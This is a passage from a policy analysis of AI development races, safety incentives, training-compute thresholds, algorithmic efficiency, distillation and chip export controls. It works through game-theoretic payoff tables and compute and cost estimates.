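Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities and the leading team is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing safety just below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e), where e is enmity. The second team does better by overtaking when s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), that is, when s is greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, the highest level of safety at which no team has a reason to overtake it, or full safety if its lead is at least e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader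 chooses safety of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

The table is based on the model's equilibria for teams with e = 1 and μ = 4. In an equilibrium, no team can gain by changing its choice alone. Where the formula gives a safety level above 1, the table uses 1.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster, 2 teams | Chance of disaster, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | μ/(ne) | 0% | 20% |
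| Only its own capability | x/(ne − e + 1) | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 23% | 45% |

More teams make a disaster more likely because the two best are usually closer in capability. Better information also makes it more likely. A team that knows nothing has to choose as if it were average, but one that knows it is slightly behind can see that a small cut in safety would put it ahead. When capability matters less, however, the risk can be lower if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, for example, it is 42% if they know everyone's and 56% if they know only their own.

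AI developers are closest to the last row, since anyone can look up how their released systems compare. But the race model doesn't fit the present market very well. It assumes one race with one winner, while real developers have released many systems and several developers have prospered at once. It also assumes that safety only causes delay, although customers may pay for a safer product. The race model fits better when developers believe that the first to build some system will gain a permanent advantage. They may then behave as the model predicts even if that belief is wrong.

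### When restraint stops paying

A simpler example shows what a rule would have to change. Suppose two developers, A and B, share a market worth 100 (all numbers here are illustrative). Each can hold a new agent back until it passes safety tests or rush it out. If both make the same choice, each gets 50. If only one rushes, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Rushing also risks an accident, with an expected cost of 10 to the developer that rushes and 25 to the other, for instance because customers lose trust in all agents. Each cell gives A's payoff first.

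| | B holds back | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 50, 50 | −5, 70 |
| A rushes | 70, −5 | 15, 15 |

If B waits, A gets 70 by rushing and 50 by waiting. If B rushes, A gets 15 by rushing and loses 5 by waiting. A does better by rushing in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both rush and get 15 each when they could have had 50 each by waiting. Rushing gains a developer 30 in market share, so it is the better choice whenever the developer's own expected accident cost is below 30. The accident cost to the other developer doesn't affect the choice, however large it is.

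Now suppose both developers face a fine of 40 for rushing, and inspectors catch three-quarters of violations. The expected fine is 30.

| | B holds back | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 50, 50 | −5, 40 |
| A rushes | 40, −5 | −15, −15 |

Holding back is now better for each developer whatever the other does, even if neither becomes more public-spirited or trusts the other. The inspections are essential because the expected fine has to exceed 20 to change the decision. If inspectors caught only a quarter of violations, the expected fine would be 10, and if developers merely promised to hold back and nobody checked, it would be zero. In both cases, both developers would still rush.

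Repeated dealings can partly replace a fine in encouraging restraint. If A and B expect to face this choice many times, each can hold back for as long as the other does and rush forever after the other has rushed once. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice if the chance of another round is above about 36%. But each must be able to see what the other did, so information about conduct makes restraint easier, although information about capability often makes it harder in the race model. An inspector could report whether a developer had completed its tests without revealing how strong its model was.

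The tables assume that the rule covers every developer. If a third developer in another country can rush without a fine, A and B both lose customers to it, which gives them a reason to lobby against the rule even if they would have welcomed one that applied to all three.

### Commercial reasons for caution

Accidents can be expensive for the developers or firms that cause them. Branwen mentions Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost about $440 million in 45 minutes when its software malfunctioned in August 2012. By the end of the year, it had agreed to merge with a competitor. Branwen argues that a trading firm can't involve many people in its software's decisions. But a firm that could lose so much so quickly also has good reason to set automatic limits on what its software may trade, which add almost no delay.

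Liability makes firms pay for some of the harm they do to others. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's answers. The sum was only a few hundred dollars, but a firm whose agent signs contracts or moves money could owe much more. In the example above, if the law made each developer pay the 25 that its accidents cost the other, its expected cost of rushing would rise from 10 to 35. That is more than the 30 it gains by rushing, so both would hold back even without inspections before release.

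Liability works less well for very large or untraceable harms. A firm can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit doesn't fully deter it from risking a disaster whose damages would far exceed its assets. Victims also have to find out whose agent harmed them and prove it.

Insurance could make firms pay each year for the risk that their agents make mistakes, even if that risk seems distant. Insurers that cover these mistakes have a reason to ask what an agent can access and to charge more for wide permissions. But they need records of past losses to set a price, and few exist for agents. Some insurers prefer to avoid the risk, and Verisk, an American company that writes standard insurance contracts, published optional exclusions for generative AI that they could use from January 2026. A firm without cover bears the whole loss, which may make it more careful or may leave the people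 it harms uncompensated.

The most dependable commercial reason for caution is that customers want agents that work. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) acknowledges that the autonomy that makes agents useful also gives them more room to misread what the user wants. In the earlier example of a firm whose agent pays invoices, if a clerk costs $40 an hour and takes a minute to check a payment, each check costs about 67 cents. If the agent pays the wrong party once in 1,000 invoices and the clerk would catch every such mistake, the expected loss from not checking a $300 invoice is 30 cents, so checking isn't worth the money. For a $20,000 invoice the expected loss is $20, so the firm should check every one.

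This firm would let its agent pay bills of up to $670 alone and require approval for larger ones, because the two costs are equal at that amount. If the agent became ten times more reliable, the limit would rise to $6,700. Firms therefore have a reason to restrict agents, but they will relax the restrictions as agents improve. The usage figures are consistent with this caution. Only 0.8% of actions on Anthropic's public service appeared irreversible, though this may be because much of the work was programming. Tinkoff and colleagues also found that the respondents who gained most from AI were more likely than others to be working to prevent unauthorised or unintended actions.

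A firm's caution mainly protects the firm itself. The clerk's check is worthwhile because the firm would bear the $20,000 loss. If the agent sent misleading messages to a million strangers, the firm might lose nothing or even gain. A fraudster is even less interested in restrictions that protect other people, although he also wants an agent that follows his instructions.

Developers of open-weight models have the weakest commercial reasons for caution. Their licences usually disclaim responsibility for what users do, and a victim may be unable to tell which model an agent ran on. After an accident, a developer that sells access can lose customers and has to answer their complaints, while one that gives its model away has fewer paying customers to lose and may never learn of the accident.

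## How much computing power the strongest agents need

Many firms gain by using stronger agents, but few may be able to create them. Premise B1 is that the strongest models need training compute that few can gather. Nearly all the compute used to create a strong agent goes into training its model, because agent software needs little or no training of its own.

### The largest training runs

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. The largest Chinese runs used about 2×10^25 FLOP, one twenty-fifth as much, according to Epoch estimates that the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) reported in October.

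Developers rarely publish the total computation used in training, but outsiders can sometimes work it out. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token of text, about 2 to make a prediction and 4 to work out how to adjust the parameters. DeepSeek reports that V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. The main stage of training therefore took at least 6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion, or about 9×10^24 FLOP.

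When a developer discloses little about a model's training, researchers have to rely on indirect signs. To find models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI looked for ones that scored at least as well on benchmarks as models it already knew had passed that threshold. This method can overestimate compute if a developer has found a way to get the same score with less.

The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, someone would have used about 3×10^27 FLOP by September 2026. Someone may have done so secretly, or developers may have found better uses for their chips. They had some reason to look for them, because Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model but wasn't markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Epoch AI's *The least understood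 driver of AI progress* estimates that GPT-5, which came out a month after Grok 4, used about a fifth as much compute. The best models of 2025 therefore needed closer to 10^26 FLOP than 5×10^26.

### Who can afford it

Chip rental prices give a rough cost for these runs. Suppose an Nvidia H100 performs 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second during training, about 40% of its maximum, and rents for $2 an hour, the low end of the rental prices for running Kimi K3.

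| Training run | Compute | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5×10^26 FLOP | 160,000 | $690 million |
| A run at California's legal threshold | 10^26 | 32,000 | $140 million |
| Largest Chinese runs | 2×10^25 | 6,400 | $28 million |
| A run at the EU's legal threshold | 10^25 | 3,200 | $14 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, main stage | 9×10^24 | 3,000 | $13 million |

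These prices cover only the compute for the final training run, not staff or data. AI companies spend most of their research compute on experiments, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) explains, so the total compute cost is probably more than twice as high.

At least five American developers have enough computing power for the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, 0.6 million. A run as large as Grok 4's would have occupied 9% of OpenAI's capacity for three months, or 26% of SpaceXAI's. Two years earlier, all of OpenAI's computing power was equivalent to about 103,000 H100s, too few to finish such a run in three months.

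Smaller developers can raise large sums. Moonshot raised $2 billion in May 2026, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). That is almost three times the rent for a training run of Grok 4's size. But Moonshot also has to pay for experiments and serve its customers, and it would struggle to find 160,000 chips. OpenAI, by comparison, has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

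More developers could reach this level. The five American developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so there are enough chips for others to join them. Hundreds of companies could already afford the final training run at 10^25 FLOP. B1 is therefore a fair description only of runs well above 10^26 FLOP.

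### Why laws count FLOP

California's SB 53, a law on frontier models, sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The figure first appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order.

A developer can use the formula above to calculate a model's training compute before the run begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. A regulator can therefore ask for precautions before training starts. The calculation also takes little effort, and rules based on compute leave out almost all small developers, who would otherwise have to prove that their models were harmless. Kembery counts both features among the main attractions of governing AI through compute.

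However, training compute is only a rough guide to ability. ChinaTalk reports that, on current estimates, no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. This puts K3 below California's threshold, despite its hacking ability.

K3 is also a sparse model, meaning that only a small share of its parameters is active for each token. Training compute depends on that share, but the other parameters still store knowledge and improve the answers. A commenter on *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* guesses that such extreme sparsity improves a model as much as using about six times the training compute. If so, a sparse run of 2×10^25 FLOP would produce as good a model as an ordinary run of 1.2×10^26. A Chinese draft rule on exporting AI models therefore adds a second limit, based on total parameters.

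A threshold on training compute also leaves out improvements made after training. Ansari's example, in which longer reasoning replaces 99% of the training compute, was illustrative, but there are some measurements. One estimate in Epoch AI's survey is that the first reasoning models did as well on certain science and mathematics tests as ordinary models with roughly ten times the training compute. Another is that a single improvement after training, such as teaching a model to use tools, usually has the same effect as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. Watson, in *Beyond Compute*, adds that a specialised system for biology or hacking may need far less compute than a general model. Better agent software can also raise a model's abilities without any further training.

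Watson proposes replacing the FLOP threshold with a score based on 13 factors, in which training resources count for only 7% and autonomy and agency for 11%. This would describe an agent better, but a regulator couldn't calculate most of the score before training, and some factors, such as a model's capacity for deception, are hard to measure at all. A FLOP threshold is more useful for deciding which models to test than for judging which are dangerous.

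### When the same ability needs less compute

Even a well-chosen threshold becomes outdated as developers find better methods. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that first took C FLOP will take C/g^t FLOP after t years. The table starts from 10^26 FLOP and uses three published values of g.

| g | Compute needed after two years | Rent for the final run |
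|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1×10^25 FLOP | $15 million |
| 6 | 2.8×10^24 | $3.9 million |
| 16 | 3.9×10^23 | $540,000 |

After two years, only a well-funded company could repeat the training run at the lowest rate, but a small group could at the highest rate. All three costs are calculated with chip rental prices held constant.

A lot therefore depends on g, which researchers have not estimated precisely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model. It assumes that a model's score is k × ln(F) + b, where F is its training compute, k measures how much extra compute raises the score, and b measures the quality of the developer's methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

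Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation differ in size but share the same methods. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so g was e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But a small change in k changes g a lot. Llama 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and a g of about 4, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and about 20. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 figure less, but they have no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range for g is 1 to 50.

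Other estimates differ partly because they measure something else. An influential estimate of 3 times a year uses data from 2012 to 2023 and covers only the first stage of training, so it leaves out most of what developers have since gained from teaching models to reason. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* covers 2023 to 2025 and includes later stages. For each level of capability, it measures how quickly the minimum compute used to reach that level fell. The median was 16 times a year, and a weighted average was 57 times.

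A commenter objected that the method seemed unreliable because its results for individual levels ranged from about 2 to 30,000. He also suspected that wasteful models such as Grok 3 had inflated the average by making their successors look efficient. When the author removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the weighted average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16. The commenter accepted this but still thought the method overstated progress, because newer models tend to be better prepared for the benchmarks and often use more compute on each answer. He nevertheless agreed that 3 was too low for catching up, and forecast a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year for one score.

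The value of g may also depend on how much compute a developer has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The transformer was 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times for modern methods as a whole, but that is five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. If the projection is right, much of the apparent progress came from using a few old inventions at a larger scale, and developers with little compute benefit less from them.

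Better training data may explain another large part of the progress. Some of that data comes from stronger models, so estimates of g can include the effects of distillation. Epoch AI's survey gives a best guess of 10 for g, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. The catch-up estimates matter more for restricting access than estimates of frontier progress, because the people a restriction is meant to keep out are trying to reach a capability that already exists. Regulators who assume a g near 3 are probably too optimistic.

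### Who gains from efficiency

Falling compute requirements don't necessarily close the gap between large and small developers. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects. Through the access effect, more people can afford an existing capability. Through the performance effect, those with the most compute can use more efficient methods to reach capabilities that nobody had before.

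Epoch AI gives tenfold as the typical gap in compute between the leading American companies and many Chinese and open-weight developers. If a new method makes training six times as efficient and both groups adopt it, each developer can do what used to take six times its compute, so the gap remains tenfold.

The follower can still reach levels the leader has already passed. If its compute grows by a factor of h each year, it reaches the leader's current level after ln(10)/ln(gh) years.

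| g | Catch-up time if the follower's compute grows fivefold a year | If its compute stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 months | 25 months |
| 6 | 8 months | 15 months |
| 16 | 6 months | 10 months |

The middle column is close to the measured lag of open-weight models, three to ten months. The agreement may be partly luck, because the calculation treats g as the same for everyone and ignores how long a training run takes. The last column shows the potential gain from denying the follower more chips, if that is possible.

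Developers behind the leaders might have better methods, since a shortage of chips forces them to be economical. DeepSeek's R1 used about 4×10^24 FLOP, while OpenAI's earlier o1 used ten times as much, according to a speculative estimate. Moonshot claims that K3 turns compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Moonshot releases 2.8 trillion parameter Kimi K3* (2026).

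Epoch AI doubts that this is enough to overcome a tenfold gap. Large developers can afford to test more ideas and to hire researchers away from smaller rivals. They can also copy any method that an open-weight developer publishes. Smaller developers need time to copy the large ones. A small academic team took seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Even a developer that understood a rival's new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

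### How much distillation saves

Distillation is a more serious threat to B1 because it helps followers more than leaders. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's outputs. In a July statement, Anthropic (2026) called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". It argued that distillation lets Chinese developers build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow, leaving them only months behind American models.

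The best evidence of scale concerns MiniMax, which may have obtained 100 billion tokens from its exchanges with Claude, according to Epoch AI. Researchers have distilled R1 into smaller models using only about 4 billion tokens, so 100 billion would be plenty. MiniMax could therefore have learned a lot from Claude, but these figures don't show how much of its models' ability came from Claude. Anthropic competes with all three companies and supports tighter controls on their chips, so it has an interest in people believing that they caught up by copying.

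K3 made the strongest form of the claim harder to defend. According to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that K3's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone". Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said a small, very talented team had made up for much of its shortage of compute through its own research. Neither comment rules out that Moonshot also trained on Claude's outputs. The practice isn't limited to Chinese companies. The American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some early training data for its own model, Inkling, according to Fortune.

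How much compute distillation saves depends on how much of the teacher's ability the student needs. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97%. On difficult science questions, it scored 34%, compared with R1's 72%. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 62% on the science questions. Distillation can reduce the compute needed for narrow skills by a factor of a hundred or more, but there is less evidence for broad ability. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of the method.

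Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably cuts the compute a follower needs severalfold, but by less than a factor of ten. If the factor is four, a tenfold compute gap shrinks to 2.5-fold. With g at 6 and compute growing fivefold a year, the catch-up time falls from eight months to about three. Blocking distillation completely might add around five months to the lag. The estimate is crude, and real followers would need longer than three months because they can't start distilling until they have access to the teacher model.

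Distillation also has limits that more data won't remove. A model learns to reason and act over many steps largely by trial and error, with a program checking whether each attempt worked. Followers have to build the exercises for this training and pay for the compute themselves, though a teacher's examples give them a better starting point. This training matters especially for agents, which may help explain why open-weight models trail by more on long tasks than on short ones. A leader can also keep its best model for itself or for selected customers, which leaves followers with a weaker teacher.

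### How long scarce compute delays others

The delay depends on who is trying to catch up. A rival developer with a tenth of the leader's compute will probably need less than a year. A group that wants to train its own model but can spend only $1 million on the final run has to wait until renting the compute is cheap enough. For a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP, that cost has to fall from about $140 million, or by a factor of 140. This takes four and a half years if g is 3, a little under three years if it is 6, and less than two if it is 16. Cheaper chips would shorten the wait, but the need for skilled staff, data and experiments would lengthen it.

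A small group has to wait years for a capability only if the developers that reach it sooner decide not to publish their models' weights, or governments stop them from publishing. At present, someone usually publishes a model with the same capability within a year, and the group can then download the weights without needing any training compute.

A fixed FLOP threshold can't track both the largest models and a particular dangerous capability. To keep covering only the largest models, a government would have to raise the threshold as training runs grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, but it assumed that the largest runs would grow faster than they have since, according to the known figures. The government would instead have to lower the threshold by some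 factor g every year if it wanted to keep covering one dangerous capability. If g is 6, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 4.6×10^23 after three years, and would then apply to a great many ordinary models.

B1 holds best for capabilities that only the newest and largest models have. Even for these, a breakthrough in method could let a small developer overtake the leaders, which Epoch AI doesn't rule out. But the leaders' advantage could also grow, because they can run more copies of the best models to speed up their research.

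## Whether chips and data centres can be controlled

Premise B2 is that authorities can find the computing power behind the strongest models and withhold it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that computing power is unusually easy to govern because authorities can detect it, count it and deny people access to it, and because it comes from very few suppliers. People can copy data, algorithms and trained models for almost nothing, but not chips.

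### Detecting, withholding and counting compute

A large training run is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, according to Sastry and colleagues. The table applies that figure to the chip counts given earlier for training in 90 days and for running Kimi K3.

| Task | H100s | Power, before cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Training run the size of Grok 4's | 160,000 | 204 megawatts |
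| Training run of 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 41 megawatts |
| Main stage of DeepSeek V4 Pro's training | 3,000 | 3.8 megawatts |
| Running one copy of Kimi K3 | 32 | 41 kilowatts |

A site that draws 200 megawatts needs permits, large cooling equipment and an agreement with a power company, and satellites can photograph it. A copy of K3 uses about as much power as a few dozen American homes. Even a large site can be hard to identify. Sastry and colleagues point out that someone could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and that most data centres also do work unrelated to AI. An inspector who has found the building still needs the operator's records to learn what the chips are doing.

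Withholding compute is possible because people can use a chip only if they hold it or rent time on it, and whoever holds it can disconnect everyone else. Governments have much less control over ideas. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Chips also have published specifications, so an authority that knows how many someone has can calculate how much training they could do. Researchers often express the total in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). But that total comes from company accounts and analysts' estimates, and no government keeps a worldwide register of chips.

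### A narrow supply chain

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, depends on those machines and makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Sastry and colleagues put TSMC's share of advanced manufacturing for outside customers at about 90% in 2020, with Samsung making the rest. They put Nvidia's share of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips at over 90%. Google's own AI chips now provide more competition, and Epoch AI estimates that about 800,000 shipped in one recent quarter, but TSMC makes those too.

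AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, made of memory chips stacked so that data can move quickly. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, used memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix in its best chip of 2025. The leading Chinese supplier, CXMT, is only beginning to make high-bandwidth memory in quantity.

This concentration gives a few governments a lot of power over new chips. ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a country cut off from them can't quickly build its own. These governments have much less power over chips that have already left the factory.

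### Who has the computing power

About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, based on Epoch AI's records of chip purchases. The American government could therefore use its own laws to regulate most of the world's AI compute through these companies.

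The remaining 29% of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents comes to more than 4 million, enough for 27 training runs of Grok 4's size at once. But these chips have many owners, few of whom could gather enough for even one such run.

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee is the largest single site. In September 2026, Epoch AI put its capacity at about 946 megawatts. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% as much computing power as Colossus 2.

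### What American export controls forbid

American controls on chip exports to China are the main test of how well a government can withhold compute, although they are meant to hold back a rival country and contain no rules about agents.

Since 2022, the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips and has usually refused licences for China, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). The rules measure a chip by its "total processing performance". The limit set in 2023 was 4,800, about 30% of an H100's score. A less powerful chip could also need a licence if it packed enough performance into a small area, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). This was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one.

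In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case in January. Shipments to China couldn't exceed half of those to American customers, and the chips had to pass through the United States for testing and a 25% tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Licence holders also had to prevent unauthorised remote use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

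China then kept out many of the chips the United States was willing to sell. By May, Washington had cleared ten Chinese firms to buy H200s, but they held off buying after guidance from the Chinese government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Nvidia did sell $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments, without saying why.

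Beijing wants its technology companies to use Chinese chips, and it reportedly also worried that the H200s might contain hidden vulnerabilities. China's shortage of compute is therefore partly its own choice, and American controls have achieved less than the shortage suggests.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate is based partly on court cases and news reports, which describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that allegedly went missing or were diverted on the way to a legitimate buyer. It also uses journalists' counts of sellers inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal, and the number of chips those sellers said they handle.

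The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that authorities and journalists discover between 10% and 80% of all smuggling. Trade records provide some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Enforcement can also be slow. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company suspected of diverting chips. The department asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026).

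These figures weaken the claim that authorities can count compute. Authorities can count chips as they leave the factory, but a few years later the best estimates of how many have reached China illegally differ by more than a factor of five.

### Renting chips abroad

Until late 2026, a Chinese company could usually rent chips abroad that it couldn't legally import. The Commerce Department had advised that providing computing capacity wasn't an export, because the provider sent the customer no hardware, software or technology. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies might rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The 9 million figure is an upper bound, since it includes most of the capacity that American developers don't use.

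On 16 November 2026, the department issued a rule to close this gap. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can also apply to chips already installed if a data centre starts using them for such a customer. Exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, but American companies that report their shipments are exempt.

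Twelve million TPP equals the computing power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the training speed assumed earlier, these chips would take about a year to complete the main stage of V4 Pro's training, so the limit would make it hard to train a competitive model at one site. A company can't avoid the limit by renting several linked data centres, because the rule adds their capacity together.

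It is too early to know how well this will work. A supplier has to find out who its customer's customers are, although Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that if a data centre refuses to provide this information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had previously asked Congress for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one.

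### Chinese production and the effect on training

China can't yet replace the chips it is denied. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The Council on Foreign Relations also estimates 4% for 2026, even with generous assumptions about Huawei's factories.

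Much of Huawei's output in 2025 and 2026 depended on foreign memory that Chinese firms had stockpiled before controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Smuggling ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supply that year would raise that share to only about 11%. Restrictions on lithography machines also prevent Huawei's manufacturer from making chips as dense as TSMC's. A breakthrough in manufacturing could overturn these forecasts, but the gap is large enough that quite big errors wouldn't close it.

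The effect on Chinese models is harder to measure. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, China had about 2 million in total, not much more than the 1.7 million that OpenAI used. A run of Grok 4's size would have occupied 8% of China's chips for three months. Such a run is therefore still possible under the controls, but they have made it harder for any one company, because many firms share those chips and need them for customers and experiments. This may help explain why, on the estimates given earlier, Chinese training runs have stayed below 10^26 FLOP.

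Forecasts also suggest that without controls, China would have much more computing power. A report described by TrendForce estimates that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would have advanced its computing capacity by at least two to three years. The Institute for Progress calculates that unrestricted sales could reduce the American advantage in compute to between 6.7 and 1.2 times, depending on Chinese demand and how the chips are used.

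A two-year lead in compute produces a shorter lead in models. In the earlier catch-up calculation with sixfold yearly gains in efficiency, a follower whose compute stopped growing trailed by seven months more than one whose compute kept pace. Export controls have slowed the growth of Chinese compute without stopping it, so they have probably added less than seven months to the lag. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites DeepSeek's R1 as evidence that export controls alone can't prevent highly capable models, which is compatible with the controls causing a delay of a few months.

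### Training across many sites

Decentralised training could make compute harder to detect by dividing a run among many small sites. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step, so they need very fast connections and usually sit in one building. With decentralised training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, often hundreds. The sites then exchange their changes to the model, average them and continue. This reduces communication so much that an ordinary internet connection can be enough.

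One of the largest public examples of decentralised training is Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the earlier formula for training compute, the run used about 4.8×10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's total. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the compute used in decentralised runs had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest ordinary runs. Growth in decentralised runs will probably slow, because it started from a tiny base and further growth requires someone to contribute a great many chips, but if both rates continued, these runs would close a thousandfold gap in about five years.

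Whether such a run could stay secret depends on its size. Covenant-72B recruited participants in public, which a secret project couldn't do. Suppose a secret project used sites with 16 H100s, each site drawing about 20 kilowatts. Five sites could complete 10^24 FLOP in a year if they lost no efficiency by working apart, and nobody would notice them from their electricity use. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need 500 sites and 8,000 chips. Inspectors would have a better chance of noticing the chip purchases, or someone involved might talk.

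Memory also limits what small sites can do. Each site usually needs to hold a full copy of the model, and training a model takes several times as much memory as running it. K3's weights alone fill twelve H200s, so a site with 16 of them couldn't train a model of that size by this method without dividing it further, which would require faster connections. Decentralised training is therefore more likely to help developers evade a low limit on training than to help them catch up with the leaders.

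### Checking where chips are

A location check could help authorities track chips after sale. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a key that only it holds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Replies to several servers narrow the area further. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem closer.

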